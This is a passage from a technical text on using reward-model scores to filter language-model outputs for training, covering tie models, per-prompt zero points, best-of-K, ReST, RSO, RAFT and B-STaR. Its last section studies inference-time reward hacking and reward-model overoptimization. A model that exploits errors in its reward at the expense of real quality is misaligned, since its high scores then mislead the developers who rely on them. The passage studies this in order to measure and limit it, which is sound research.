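| 0 | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% |
| 1 (B against C) | 57.6% / 26.9% / 15.5% | 50.7% / 30.7% / 18.6% |
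| 3 (A against D) | 90.9% / 6.6% / 2.4% | 78.6% / 17.5% / 3.9% |

When a rater chooses one of two answers rather than calling a tie, Davidson's model keeps the odds at $e^{r_i - r_j}$, so its scores mean the same as ordinary Bradley-Terry scores. Rao and Kupper's model does not preserve these odds, but it has a clearer explanation of why ties happen. *TODO* develops a three-way model for training language models, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts DPO to handle ties.

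These models treat a tie as evidence that two answers are about equally good, which is wrong if the rater couldn't weigh safety against usefulness. Philosophers distinguish the two cases by improving one option slightly. Suppose raters can't choose between A and B, and the developer corrects a small error in A. If A and B were equal, raters should prefer the corrected A to B. If they clearly prefer the corrected A to the original but still can't choose between it and B, B can't be equal to both versions. A single "no preference" button doesn't record this difference, and the zeros that Saravanan and colleagues count also combine ties with incomparable pairs. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would let the developer fit a tie model to the first kind of response and handle the second with an explicit rule.

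### A separate zero for every prompt

Adding a constant to all scores leaves Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. When raters compare only answers to the same prompt, which is the usual practice, there is a separate free constant for every prompt. Let $c_x$ be any number that depends only on the prompt $x$, and add it to the scores of both answers in a comparison:

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_w + c_x) - (r_l + c_x)\big) = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

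The constant cancels in every comparison, so the loss stays the same whatever its value.

Suppose the reward model gives the answers to one prompt scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the answers to another prompt −1, −2, −3 and −4. If raters' preferences have the same pattern for both prompts, swapping the two sets of scores would fit the data equally well. Yet a filter that keeps every answer scoring above 0.5 keeps two answers to the first prompt and none to the second, even though the comparisons contain no evidence that the second prompt's answers are worse.

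Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect many uses of the scores. Best-of-K only compares answers to the same prompt. In the ideal RLHF solution, the constant multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor, which normalization removes. In DPO, a term that depends only on the prompt also cancels. The constant matters when a developer applies one cutoff to a whole dataset or keeps the top tenth of all answers, because both compare scores across prompts. A reward model that works well in reinforcement learning may therefore fail as this kind of filter.

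In practice, the training procedure determines the constants, not the data. A reward model uses the same weights for all prompts, so it may well give similar prompts similar constants, and these might even reflect quality to some extent. An explicit penalty on large scores has a more predictable effect. If the scores can take any value and the loss includes the sum of their squares, as in the version Siththaranjan and colleagues analyze, the best fit makes the scores for each prompt average exactly zero. In the example, a cutoff at zero would then keep the top two answers to each prompt, even if all four answers to one were excellent and all four to the other were useless.

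There is little direct evidence on how close real reward models come to having the same zero point for every prompt. RewardBench accuracy can't provide any, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all of that prompt's scores doesn't change the result. *HelpSteer2-Preference* recommends filtering with ratings models but doesn't measure how much the Bradley-Terry constants vary between prompts. A developer could check by training two reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. If the models give similar score gaps within prompts but differ in which prompts have high average scores, those averages are largely arbitrary. Similar averages would be weaker evidence that the scores are comparable across prompts, since both models could have the same bias, so the developer should also compare the averages with human grades for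 a sample of prompts.

Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues, whose simulations favored such comparisons, also argue on theoretical grounds that raters should find these answers easier to tell apart, because they usually differ more in quality than answers to the same prompt. In their example with normally distributed scores, raters label 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality does within them, the figure for cross-prompt pairs comes to 72.5 percent.

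Like the simulations, this argument assumes a common scale. Even with well-matched pairs, estimating the constant shift between two prompts to within half a point takes about 60 comparisons. A network that generalizes across prompts could need far fewer per prompt, but its estimates would then depend on how well it generalizes.

### Neither answer is good enough

A common zero would make scores comparable between prompts without showing which answers are any good. If every candidate is bad, the least bad one still wins its comparisons. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting raters reject all the answers on the screen. They treat rejection as one more option in a Luce choice and fix its score at zero. When a rater sees $J$ answers, the probabilities are

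$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}$$

The score $R_i$ is now the log-odds that a rater picks answer $i$ over rejection, so a positive score means raters would accept the answer more often than not.

Letting raters reject both responses makes it possible to determine the constant that pairwise verdicts leave unknown. If A and B have scores of 2 and 1, raters reject both 9 percent of the time. If the scores are −1 and −2, they reject both 67 percent of the time. Among raters who do choose, 73.1 percent pick A in both cases. The zero point still depends on the prompt, because people demand more of a factual answer than of a playful one. Rho and Lee build this into the model on purpose. If a poem and a tax explanation both score 1, each is equally far above the minimum raters will accept for that request.

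Rho and Lee tested the idea on film reviews. A small language model, trained to write positive reviews, continued the openings of negative ones. A sentiment classifier's score served as the true quality of each continuation, with zero as the border between acceptable and unacceptable. Simulated raters picked one of two continuations or rejected both, and Rho and Lee trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices. They then counted false acceptances on new prompts, where the reward model gave the winning continuation a positive score but the continuation was unacceptable.

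Taking the best of 32 candidates instead of a single one raised the number of false acceptances from 104 to 210, even though average quality improved. Each extra bad candidate increases the chance that the reward model scores one too high. If 5 percent of the answers to a hopeless prompt score above zero by mistake, the best of 16 will score above zero 56 percent of the time.

Rho and Lee therefore raise the cutoff as the number of candidates grows. They collect scores on prompts that the model almost never answers acceptably, and set the cutoff so that the best of N answers passes no more often than a single answer did with a cutoff of zero. In their main test, the model generated 16 candidates and stopped if the best scored above 0.599. Otherwise it generated 16 more, and the cutoff rose to 0.748. False acceptances fell from 210 to 63, while average true quality fell only from 0.486 to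 0.466.

The stricter cutoff raised the share of accepted answers that were truly acceptable from 88.0 to 94.3 percent. But these percentages, together with the counts of false acceptances, imply that it also accepted about a third fewer good answers. That loss may be acceptable when generating candidates takes little compute. The test was also easy, because the simulated raters followed exactly the formula that the researchers then fitted.

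Near-duplicate answers distort this choice, as they do any Luce choice. If a rater rejects an answer half the time, adding a close paraphrase should hardly change that, but the formula predicts the rater will reject both only a third of the time. Rho and Lee accept this as an approximation. A developer can limit this error by always showing the same number of answers.

Developers also need to keep the rejections in their original proportion. Throwing away half of them to balance the dataset adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$ to every score, so answers that raters usually reject can score above zero. Discarding all of them removes the evidence about where zero lies. *HelpSteer2-Preference* did this with pairs in which annotators found neither answer valid.

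The option to reject also brings back the effect of raters' strictness, which pairwise comparison had removed. The fitted zero depends on the mix of strict and lenient raters, so it will change if the developer hires different ones.

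## Choosing which outputs to keep

Once every candidate has a score, the developer needs a rule for choosing which ones to keep. Two filters with the same reward model but different rules can keep quite different answers. Some rules use only the order of the scores, while others depend on the gaps between them or on where zero lies.

### The rules

Best-of-K is the simplest. Every prompt contributes exactly one answer, its highest-scoring candidate, however good or bad the candidates are.

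A developer can instead put the candidates for all prompts in a single list and keep the top fraction. Lambert works through a case with five prompts and four candidates each. The best answer to each prompt scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, respectively. The five best answers overall score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, so the third prompt gets two places and the fifth gets none. The average score rises from 0.76 to 0.78, but the model no longer trains on the fifth prompt. If 0.4 were added to all of the fifth prompt's scores, they would fit the raters' comparisons equally well, but that prompt would take at least two of the five places.

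A cutoff keeps every candidate above some score, so the number kept varies. The best-known method that uses one is ReST (Reinforced Self-Training), from 2023. *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) describes ReST as alternating a Grow step, in which the model generates a large dataset, with several Improve steps that all train on that dataset. The cutoff can rise with each Improve step, so the model trains on fewer, higher-scoring outputs without generating new ones. In the running example, cutoffs of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 keep A, B and C for the first pass, A and B for the second, and only A for the third.

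To apply Luce choice, a developer who has scores for the K candidates draws one at random according to the Luce probabilities. This imitates users clicking on their favorite image.

Statistical rejection sampling also selects at random, but it judges each candidate against the best one in the pool. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, use it in a method they call RSO:

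1. Generate a pool of candidates for the prompt, score them, and find the highest score, $r_{\max}$.
2. Give each candidate an acceptance probability of $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a temperature that the developer sets.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and keep the candidate if the number is below its acceptance probability.
4. Set the kept candidates aside, find the highest score among the rest, and repeat until enough have passed.

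With $\beta = 1$, the first pass always keeps A, and keeps B with probability 0.368, C with 0.135 and D with 0.050. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probabilities for B, C and D fall to 0.135, 0.018 and 0.002. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the top answers survive, and the filter becomes best-of-K or its top-few variant. As $\beta$ grows, every answer's probability of being kept approaches 1. For values in between, if the pool is large, the kept answers follow the distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$, which is the ideal solution of the RLHF objective. Liu and colleagues treat $\beta$ as a measure of trust in the reward model, and recommend a small value only if that model is accurate and robust.

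A knockout selects one output in K − 1 comparisons and needs no scores. A judge compares the candidates in pairs, then compares the winners with each other until one is left. If the judge is perfectly consistent, this gives the same result as best-of-K. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the bracket is random, A wins a knockout among the four answers 68.7 percent of the time, slightly more than the 64.4 percent it gets when a rater picks one of the four directly. A's chance ranges from 65.8 percent if it meets B first to 73.5 percent if it meets D first.

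A developer who has only a pairwise judge can still score candidates, as RSO does, by comparing each one with the same baseline answer and using its log-odds of winning as the score. A candidate that beats the baseline with probability 0.881 scores 2. Scoring K candidates this way takes K comparisons, while comparing every pair would take K(K − 1)/2. Because each score depends on a single opponent, the method assumes that the judge's preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model.

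### What each rule needs from the scores

One way to compare the rules is to ask which changes to the scores would leave the kept set the same.

| Rule | What it needs | Harmless changes to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | Order within each prompt | Any change that preserves the order, even a different one for each prompt |
| Knockout | A winner for each pair judged | Not applicable, since it uses no scores |
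| Luce choice | Meaningful differences (no scores if people choose) | Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores |
| Statistical rejection sampling | Meaningful differences | Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores |
| Top fraction over all prompts | A common zero and unit across prompts | Any order-preserving change applied identically to every prompt |
| Fixed or rising cutoff | A common zero and unit across prompts | None, unless the cutoff moves as well |

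Comparisons between outputs for the same prompt can determine their order and, if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the differences between their scores, but not a zero point shared across prompts. An ordinary reward model therefore supports the first four rules much better than the last two.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, chose best-of-K partly because it uses only the ranks of the answers, so rescaling the scores has no effect. RAFT (Reward rAnked FineTuning) generates K answers per prompt, trains on the best, and repeats with the new model. The paper also describes a version that subtracts a penalty from an answer's score if the current model gives it a higher probability than the original model did. That version depends on the differences between scores, because doubling all the scores would halve the relative weight of the penalty.

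### One round with the four answers

Suppose a model writes A, B, C and D equally often, the developer filters its output once, and the retrained model reproduces the kept set exactly. Candidates are independent draws, so the model may write the same answer twice. Best-of-2 keeps A unless neither draw is A, which gives A a share of $1 - (3/4)^2 = 0.4375$. It keeps B if there is a B and no A, which gives $(3/4)^2 - (1/2)^2 = 0.3125$. In general, if $F_i$ is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than answer $i$, and $F_i^-$ is the probability that it scores strictly lower, the new share is

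$$q_i' = F_i^K - (F_i^-)^K$$

For Luce choice with K = 2, the new share depends on how often $i$ beats a random opponent:

$$q_i' = 2 q_i \sum_j q_j\, \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

For A, this is $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 \times (0.5 + 0.731 + 0.881 + 0.953) = 0.383$. The table also lists some other rules and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the original.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Average score | Distance from original |
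|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Luce choice, K = 2 | 0.383 | 0.298 | 0.202 | 0.117 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.4375 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 1.13 | 0.17 |
| Statistical rejection, $\beta = 1$ | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 1.49 | 0.44 |
| Cutoff at 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.684 | 0.254 | 0.059 | 0.004 | 1.62 | 0.59 |

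The cutoff and statistical rejection reach nearly the same average score, but the cutoff moves the model much further. It removes C and D completely and keeps A and B without favoring either. Statistical rejection reaches its average with the smallest possible distance, because it samples from the distribution that solves the RLHF objective. Best-of-4 is also close to optimal, with a distance of 0.59 when the minimum for its average score is 0.58.

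### How far best-of-K moves the model

There is a simple formula for the distance under best-of-K. Replace each answer by its percentile $v$ among everything the model might write for the prompt, so that a random answer is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of K random answers then has density $K v^{K-1}$, and its KL divergence from the uniform distribution is

$$\int_0^1 K v^{K-1} \log\big(K v^{K-1}\big)\, dv = \log K - \frac{K-1}{K}$$

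This gives 0.19 for K = 2, 0.64 for K = 4, 1.84 for K = 16 and 2.50 for K = 32.

The formula is exact if the model never writes the same answer twice and no two answers have the same score. Otherwise it is an upper bound, because a frequent answer covers a range of percentiles and the model can't shift probability within that range. The bound should be close to exact for long answers, which a model rarely repeats word for word, but it can be far off when there are only four possible answers. In the running example, the true distance at K = 16 is 1.33, and no value of K can raise it above $\log 4 = 1.39$, the distance of a model that always writes A.

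*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives a tighter bound for such cases. If the best answer has probability $\varepsilon$ under the original model, the distance is at most

$$\int_0^{1-\varepsilon} K v^{K-1} \log\big(K v^{K-1}\big)\, dv + \big(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^K\big) \log\frac{1 - (1-\varepsilon)^K}{\varepsilon}$$

This treats the best answer as a single block and everything else as continuous. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and K = 16, it gives 1.34, which is close to the true value.

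Neither formula contains the scores, so the distance measures how strongly the filter selects, not how well. With the same K, a reward model that ranked long answers first for no good reason would move the model about as far as a perfect one.

### How many candidates, and how varied

Doubling the number of candidates, K, doubles the compute needed to generate them, while the best score rises more slowly as K grows. Dong and colleagues show that if scores have a fixed range, the average best score exceeds the average score of all candidates by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\log K}$. Going from 8 candidates to 32 raises that limit by only 29 percent.

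Their experiments follow the same pattern. They started from a LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on the preferred answers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. In each round they took 2,048 prompts, kept the best of K answers to each, and trained on those for two epochs. The average reward on new prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.18 with K = 8, 2.25 with K = 16 and 2.33 with K = 32, so the first eight candidates produced most of the gain. Larger values of K added less time than the number of extra candidates suggests, because training settled in 10 to 12 rounds, compared with 15 to 18 for K = 8. In runs at a slightly higher sampling temperature, total time rose only from 5 hours to about 7.

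The same reward model selected the training answers and graded the result, which biases the grades in the filter's favor. But human judges also preferred the K = 32 model to the K = 8 model, choosing the former on 40 of 100 prompts and the latter on 24, with 36 ties.

The sampling temperature controls how varied the candidates are. A high temperature makes unlikely words more likely, which widens the choice but lowers the quality of a typical answer. Dong and colleagues tried three temperatures with K = 8:

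| Temperature | Average reward of the best of 8 at the start | Reward after retraining | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.41 | 2.20 | 0.581 |
| 0.85 | 2.91 | 2.18 | 0.588 |
| 1.0 | 2.48 | 2.14 | 0.605 |

The lowest temperature gave far better training answers but a final model that was hardly better, and it left the vocabulary less varied than at the start (0.597). At temperature 1.0 with K = 32, the reward was 2.29 and the variety 0.611. Dong and colleagues therefore suggest using the highest temperature at which the model still writes sensible text, with a larger K to make up for the lower typical quality. The table also shows that even after many rounds of retraining, an average answer from the new model scored lower than the best of eight from the old one.

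The best sampling temperature changes as training proceeds. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) found that after rounds of preference training, the highest scores among 10 to 100 samples came at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3. They concluded that developers with a limited compute budget have to keep readjusting the temperature.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, automate the adjustment for reasoning problems. Their score combines a check of the final answer with a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. So it is not a Bradley-Terry score, and a cutoff makes more sense for it. Before each round, they try several temperatures and cutoffs on a small sample of prompts (600 in the mathematics runs) and choose the combination with the highest average "balance score". For one prompt this is

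$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\, 1\right) \cdot \frac{n'}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of answers kept, $n'$ is the number of different correct answers among them, and $n^*$ is the number of correct answers the developer wants per prompt. With $n^* = 8$, keeping only two answers, both correct, gives 0.25. Keeping all 64 candidates when 16 are correct also gives 0.25, for the opposite reason. Keeping 12, of which 9 are correct, gives 0.75.

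In B-STaR's mathematics runs, the chosen temperature rose from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 by the fifth, since the main difficulty shifts from getting correct answers to getting new ones as the model improves. The cutoff fell only slightly, from 0 to −0.1. This is compatible with using a rising cutoff to filter old candidates more strictly on each pass, because B-STaR generates new candidates from a better model.

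Starting from Mistral-7B, Zeng and colleagues compared this with the same training loop at fixed settings:

| Settings | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Both fixed | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| Temperature adjusted | 53.1% | 25.0% |
| Cutoff adjusted | 49.1% | 24.6% |
| Both adjusted | 53.8% | 27.8% |

Temperature accounts for most of the gain on the easier test. With the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, adjusting both settings added only 1.9 points on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

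A filter can keep only answers that the model writes, whatever the choice of K or temperature. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) reports that a version of ReST for mathematics and code produced large gains in how often a single attempt succeeds. It also notes that the success rate of a single attempt from the retrained model may still be lower than the rate at which at least one of many attempts succeeds.

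### Which model writes the candidates

The candidates don't have to come from the model that will train on them. For Meta's Llama 2 Chat, only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers for the filter, and the smaller models trained on its best ones. Touvron and colleagues left studying the effect of this to future work, but RAFT includes a small test. GPT-Neo-2.7B started with an average reward of −1.23. It reached 0.21 when it trained on its own best answers and 0.74 when it trained on LLaMA-7B's. Another model's answers can therefore help a weak model considerably, although the method is then partly distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

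Llama 2 Chat went through five rounds of preference training. In each round, the team sampled K answers per prompt from the most recent model, scored them with the best reward model available, and trained on the top answer. The early rounds used only this method. Later rounds then trained the resulting model further with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Up to the third version of the model, Touvron and colleagues selected answers only from the previous version's samples. Scores kept improving, but the third version was worse at writing rhyming lines in poems. Rhyme presumably counted for little in the scores, so the filter didn't select for it, and each version could learn only from what the version before it still did well. The team then also kept the top answers from all earlier versions. They say this solved the problem and considerably improved performance, but they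 give no figures. They noticed the loss by reading the poems, which suggests that developers should keep some tests that don't depend on the reward model.

### Duplicates and prompts without a clear winner

If five of eight candidates are copies of the top-scoring answer, best-of-K keeps one copy, while a cutoff keeps all five if the answer passes. The extra copies reflect how often the model writes that answer, so they aren't necessarily a mistake, but they devote more of the training to it. RSO avoids duplicates by drawing only distinct candidates, and the balance score in B-STaR counts only distinct correct answers.

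Deciding which outputs count as different is harder than removing exact copies, which misses paraphrases. For mathematics, Zeng and colleagues measured variety by the share of distinct equations in the correct solutions. With a filter that checked only the final answer, that share fell sharply over nine rounds. Adding a process reward model prevented most of the decline. They attribute this to selecting for good reasoning rather than for the approach the model already used most.

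A similar problem arises between prompts. If every candidate above a cutoff is kept, easy prompts dominate the kept set, since most of their candidates pass. The cap of 1 in the balance score prevents this, because correct answers beyond $n^*$ don't raise a prompt's score. Best-of-K doesn't need such a cap.

Best-of-K has a different weakness in that it keeps an answer even when all the candidates score alike. Under Bradley-Terry, a gap of 0.1 between the top two scores means raters would prefer the first answer only 52.5 percent of the time, so the choice is close to random. Training on the winner does little harm because the answer resembles what the model would have written anyway, but it teaches the model very little about what raters prefer.

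A developer can find these prompts by comparing the highest score with the median. Unlike a cutoff, this difference doesn't require scores for different prompts to share a zero point. Touvron and colleagues plotted it, averaged over prompts, as the potential gain from filtering, and found that it grows with the number of samples. If the difference is small because the candidates are nearly identical, the developer can raise the temperature. If the candidates differ but score the same, the reward model may be unable to judge responses to this kind of prompt. A few human comparisons would show whether people can. If people see no difference, dropping the prompt saves training time. The developer can't tell from the scores alone whether the candidates are equally good or equally bad.

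### Training on the best answer or on pairs

In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) objects that a model trained only on winning outputs learns nothing from its mistakes. The alternative is to keep each winning output paired with the losing output and train on the pairs with a loss such as DPO.

Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches. They sampled 64 candidates per prompt from a 770-million-parameter model at a temperature of 0.7, and used statistical rejection with $\beta = 0.5$ to choose 8. They formed pairs from these, used the reward model to label the winner of each pair, and trained on the labeled pairs. They also ran one round each of RAFT and ReST. For ReST, they kept answers with a reward above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then used PaLM 2-L to compare each model's output with a reference text.

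| Training data | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, Anthropic dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer only (RAFT) | 53.8% | 25.0% |
| Answers above a cutoff (ReST) | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| Original human-judged pairs (DPO) | 67.7% | 24.0% |
| Pairs of the model's own answers, unfiltered | 69.0% | 39.6% |
| Pairs after statistical rejection (RSO) | 71.9% | 41.0% |

All three kinds of pairs did better than single answers on summaries, and pairs of the model's own answers did much better on dialogues. The original human-judged pairs did no better than RAFT on dialogues, so including rejected answers helped there only when both answers came from the model in training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RAFT and ReST, which were designed for repeated rounds, and it comes from the team that proposed the rival method.

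Most of the improvement on dialogues came from using fresh pairs, and the filter itself added 1.4 points. With an 11-billion-parameter model, the filter added 3.5 points on dialogues and 0.4 on summaries. Human raters saw a larger effect. They compared summaries from three models and chose RSO's as the best 48 percent of the time, DPO's 21 percent of the time, and those from the model trained on unfiltered pairs 10 percent of the time.

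A common shortcut is to pair the best candidate with the worst. Liu and colleagues didn't test it, but their results give some reason for caution. RSO's pairs presumably have smaller score gaps than random pairs, because statistical rejection favors high-scoring answers, yet they worked better. In the running example, a best-worst pair teaches the model to prefer A to D. If the model already rarely writes D, it may learn more from comparing A with B. But reward models make fewer mistakes when the gap is wide, so best-worst pairs have more reliable labels. The better choice probably depends on how accurately the reward model ranks the highest-scoring candidates.

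The same paper tested whether a knockout gives better pairs than a single round of comparisons. With 8 candidates, a single round produces 4 pairs and a full knockout produces 7, and the extra pairs come from the stronger candidates. With all 64 candidates, the knockout raised the PaLM 2-L win rate on summaries from 68.8 to 71.1 percent. With the 8 that had passed statistical rejection, it changed the rate from 71.9 to 71.7 percent. Statistical rejection and the knockout both seem to concentrate training on good answers, so adding the knockout after rejection gave no further gain.

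### Current recipes

Lambert's September 2026 edition describes a recipe close to the one in Llama 2, and lists sampling temperatures of 0.7 to 1.0 as common. Some developers mix candidates from several models, but there is no established way to do this. Lambert writes that no developer has released clear details of how they fine-tune on the kept set, so it is hard to say what the largest laboratories do.

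Generating the candidates takes the most compute. In Patel's example, a developer who generates 10 candidates for each of 100,000 prompts produces a million answers and discards 900,000. The extra generation is worthwhile only if the selected answers are better for training than randomly chosen ones.

Lambert's companion code tests the filtering with matched pairs of runs on GSM8K. In the first pair, one run trains on the top answer to each prompt and its control trains on a random one. The second pair compares the top answers across all prompts with randomly chosen answers. If a filtered run doesn't beat its control, either the reward model or the set of candidates isn't providing a useful signal. Comparing the filtered model with the model before training would not show this, since training on random samples can also change performance.

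A filter that beats its random control may still do worse than training on every candidate, because it discards so much data. A developer who already has the candidates should therefore also train on the full set for comparison.

Some newer methods use the filter to choose starting points for further training. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses the reward to select the beginnings of promising solutions. The model then writes new endings from those points and learns from them by reinforcement learning instead of imitating the selected text. On coding benchmarks, this did better than DPO on filtered data and better than two standard reinforcement learning methods. The filter still finds good material in a large pool, and the model can also learn from the endings that fail.

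## How strong selection exploits errors in the scores

Some candidates get a higher score than they deserve and some a lower one. These errors may balance out in a random sample, but they don't among the top scorers, because a candidate is more likely to reach the top if its score is too high. The same thing happens in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Economists call this the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to best-of-K.

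### Why overestimates gather at the top

Suppose true quality and scoring error are independent standard normal variables, and the score is their sum. Half the variation in scores then comes from quality and half from error, so an answer that scores $s$ has an expected quality of $s/2$. For normal variables in general, with quality $q$ and error $e$, the rule is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[q] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[s]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

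If the scores of A, B, C and D arose this way, A's expected quality would be 1 instead of 2, and D's would be −0.5 instead of −1. A would still be the best choice, but the probability that it is really better than B would be only 69 percent.

The highest of four standard normal draws averages 1.03. Scores here have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the best of 4 has an expected score of 1.46 and an expected true quality of half that, 0.73. The best of 16 has an expected score of 2.50 and an expected true quality of 1.25. The overestimate therefore grows from 0.73 to 1.25 points, but true quality grows by the same amount. With normal errors, raising K always improves quality on average, but by less than it raises the score.

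### Rare large errors and errors that follow length

The result is very different if errors are usually small but occasionally huge. Suppose the score equals true quality for 99 percent of answers, and the other 1 percent contain something that adds 10 points to the score without improving the answer, such as an impressive but irrelevant table. One of these flawed answers is selected whenever the candidates include any. The chance of this is 4 percent with 4 candidates, 15 percent with 16, 47 percent with 64 and 92 percent with 256.

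| K | Score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Quality, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.51 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.83 |

The scorer with rare errors is the better one at K = 16 and much the worse one at K = 256.

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are far more common than under the normal curve. A standard normal variable exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, while a Student t variable with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed model, does so about once in 200. If quality is normal and errors follow such a t distribution, a very high score nearly always means a large error. As K grows, the quality of the top-scoring candidate eventually falls back to the average. Khalaf and colleagues cite a 2024 paper, *Catastrophic Goodhart*, for the finding that reinforcement learning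 can have the same problem.

Errors can also grow with a visible feature of the answer. Let $L$ be an answer's length in standard deviations from the mean, and let $u$ be everything else about its quality, independent of length and standard normal. Suppose padding annoys readers, so true quality is $u - cL$, but the reward model likes it, so the score is $u + bL$. If $m_K$ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, the quality of the best of K is

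$$m_K\,\frac{1 - bc}{\sqrt{1 + b^2}}$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the top-scoring of 16 candidates has a quality of 0.62. With $b = 2$ its quality is zero, and selection has no effect on quality at any K. With $b = 3$ its quality is −0.28, and generating more candidates lowers it further.

### The 2022 experiments with a simulated judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, used them to pick the best of K answers, and scored the picks with the gold model.

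The gold score first rose with K and then fell. They fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance between the selected answers and the original model, which depends only on K. The peak is at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain is 0.64 at K = 4, 0.90 at K = 16, 1.00 at its peak near K = 148, and 0.81 at K = 10,000. On a curve like this, a developer who stops well short of the peak loses very little. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to K = 1,000 and then tested it at K = 60,000, where it still fitted.

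They attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Ordinary noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the score being maximized, which affects $\alpha$. The fall in the gold score, which $\beta$ describes, comes mostly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

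Larger reward models did better. Both coefficients changed smoothly as the models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and $\beta$ fell. More comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple rule for their effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same data didn't improve the results, but using four times as much new data improved them substantially. Increasing the size of the model that wrote the answers from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters reduced the benefit of selection but barely changed where the peak occurred.

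The labels always agreed with the gold judge, so every failure came from the fitted network. Gao and colleagues name the experiment's main limitation as its inability to show what happens when raters are wrong.

### Newer results on best-of-K

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold judge of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates for each of 128 test prompts. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each reward model reached at any K. This peak score closely followed a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, which explained between 94.7 and 99.2 percent of the variation. So the peak does depend on the amount of data in a simple way, although for the smallest reward models a line in $\log M$ fitted about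 as well. The close fit from 600 comparisons upward also makes a threshold at 2,000 unlikely for these models. They started from much better pretrained networks than the earlier reward models, which may explain the difference.

The rule implies steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons. In the theory behind it, the gain can't exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality and $p$ is the chance that an answer in the comparison data is also a possible answer to the new prompt. Even with $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this limit by only 37 percent. More data also justifies a larger K under the theory, but the theory doesn't determine precisely how large. With 10,000 comparisons and $p = 1$, its lower and upper bounds on the K at which extra candidates stop helping are about 400 and 54,000.

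One step in the proof shows that if each score is the true expected quality given all the comparisons, the average score of the selected answers equals their average quality, under any selection rule that uses only those comparisons. Stronger selection may then fail to raise quality, but it can't lower it. So if quality falls, the fitted scores must differ from those expectations in a way that changes the ranking. In the normal example, halving every score would correct the overestimates without changing the ranking, whereas correcting the rare large errors would move the overrated answers off the top of the list.

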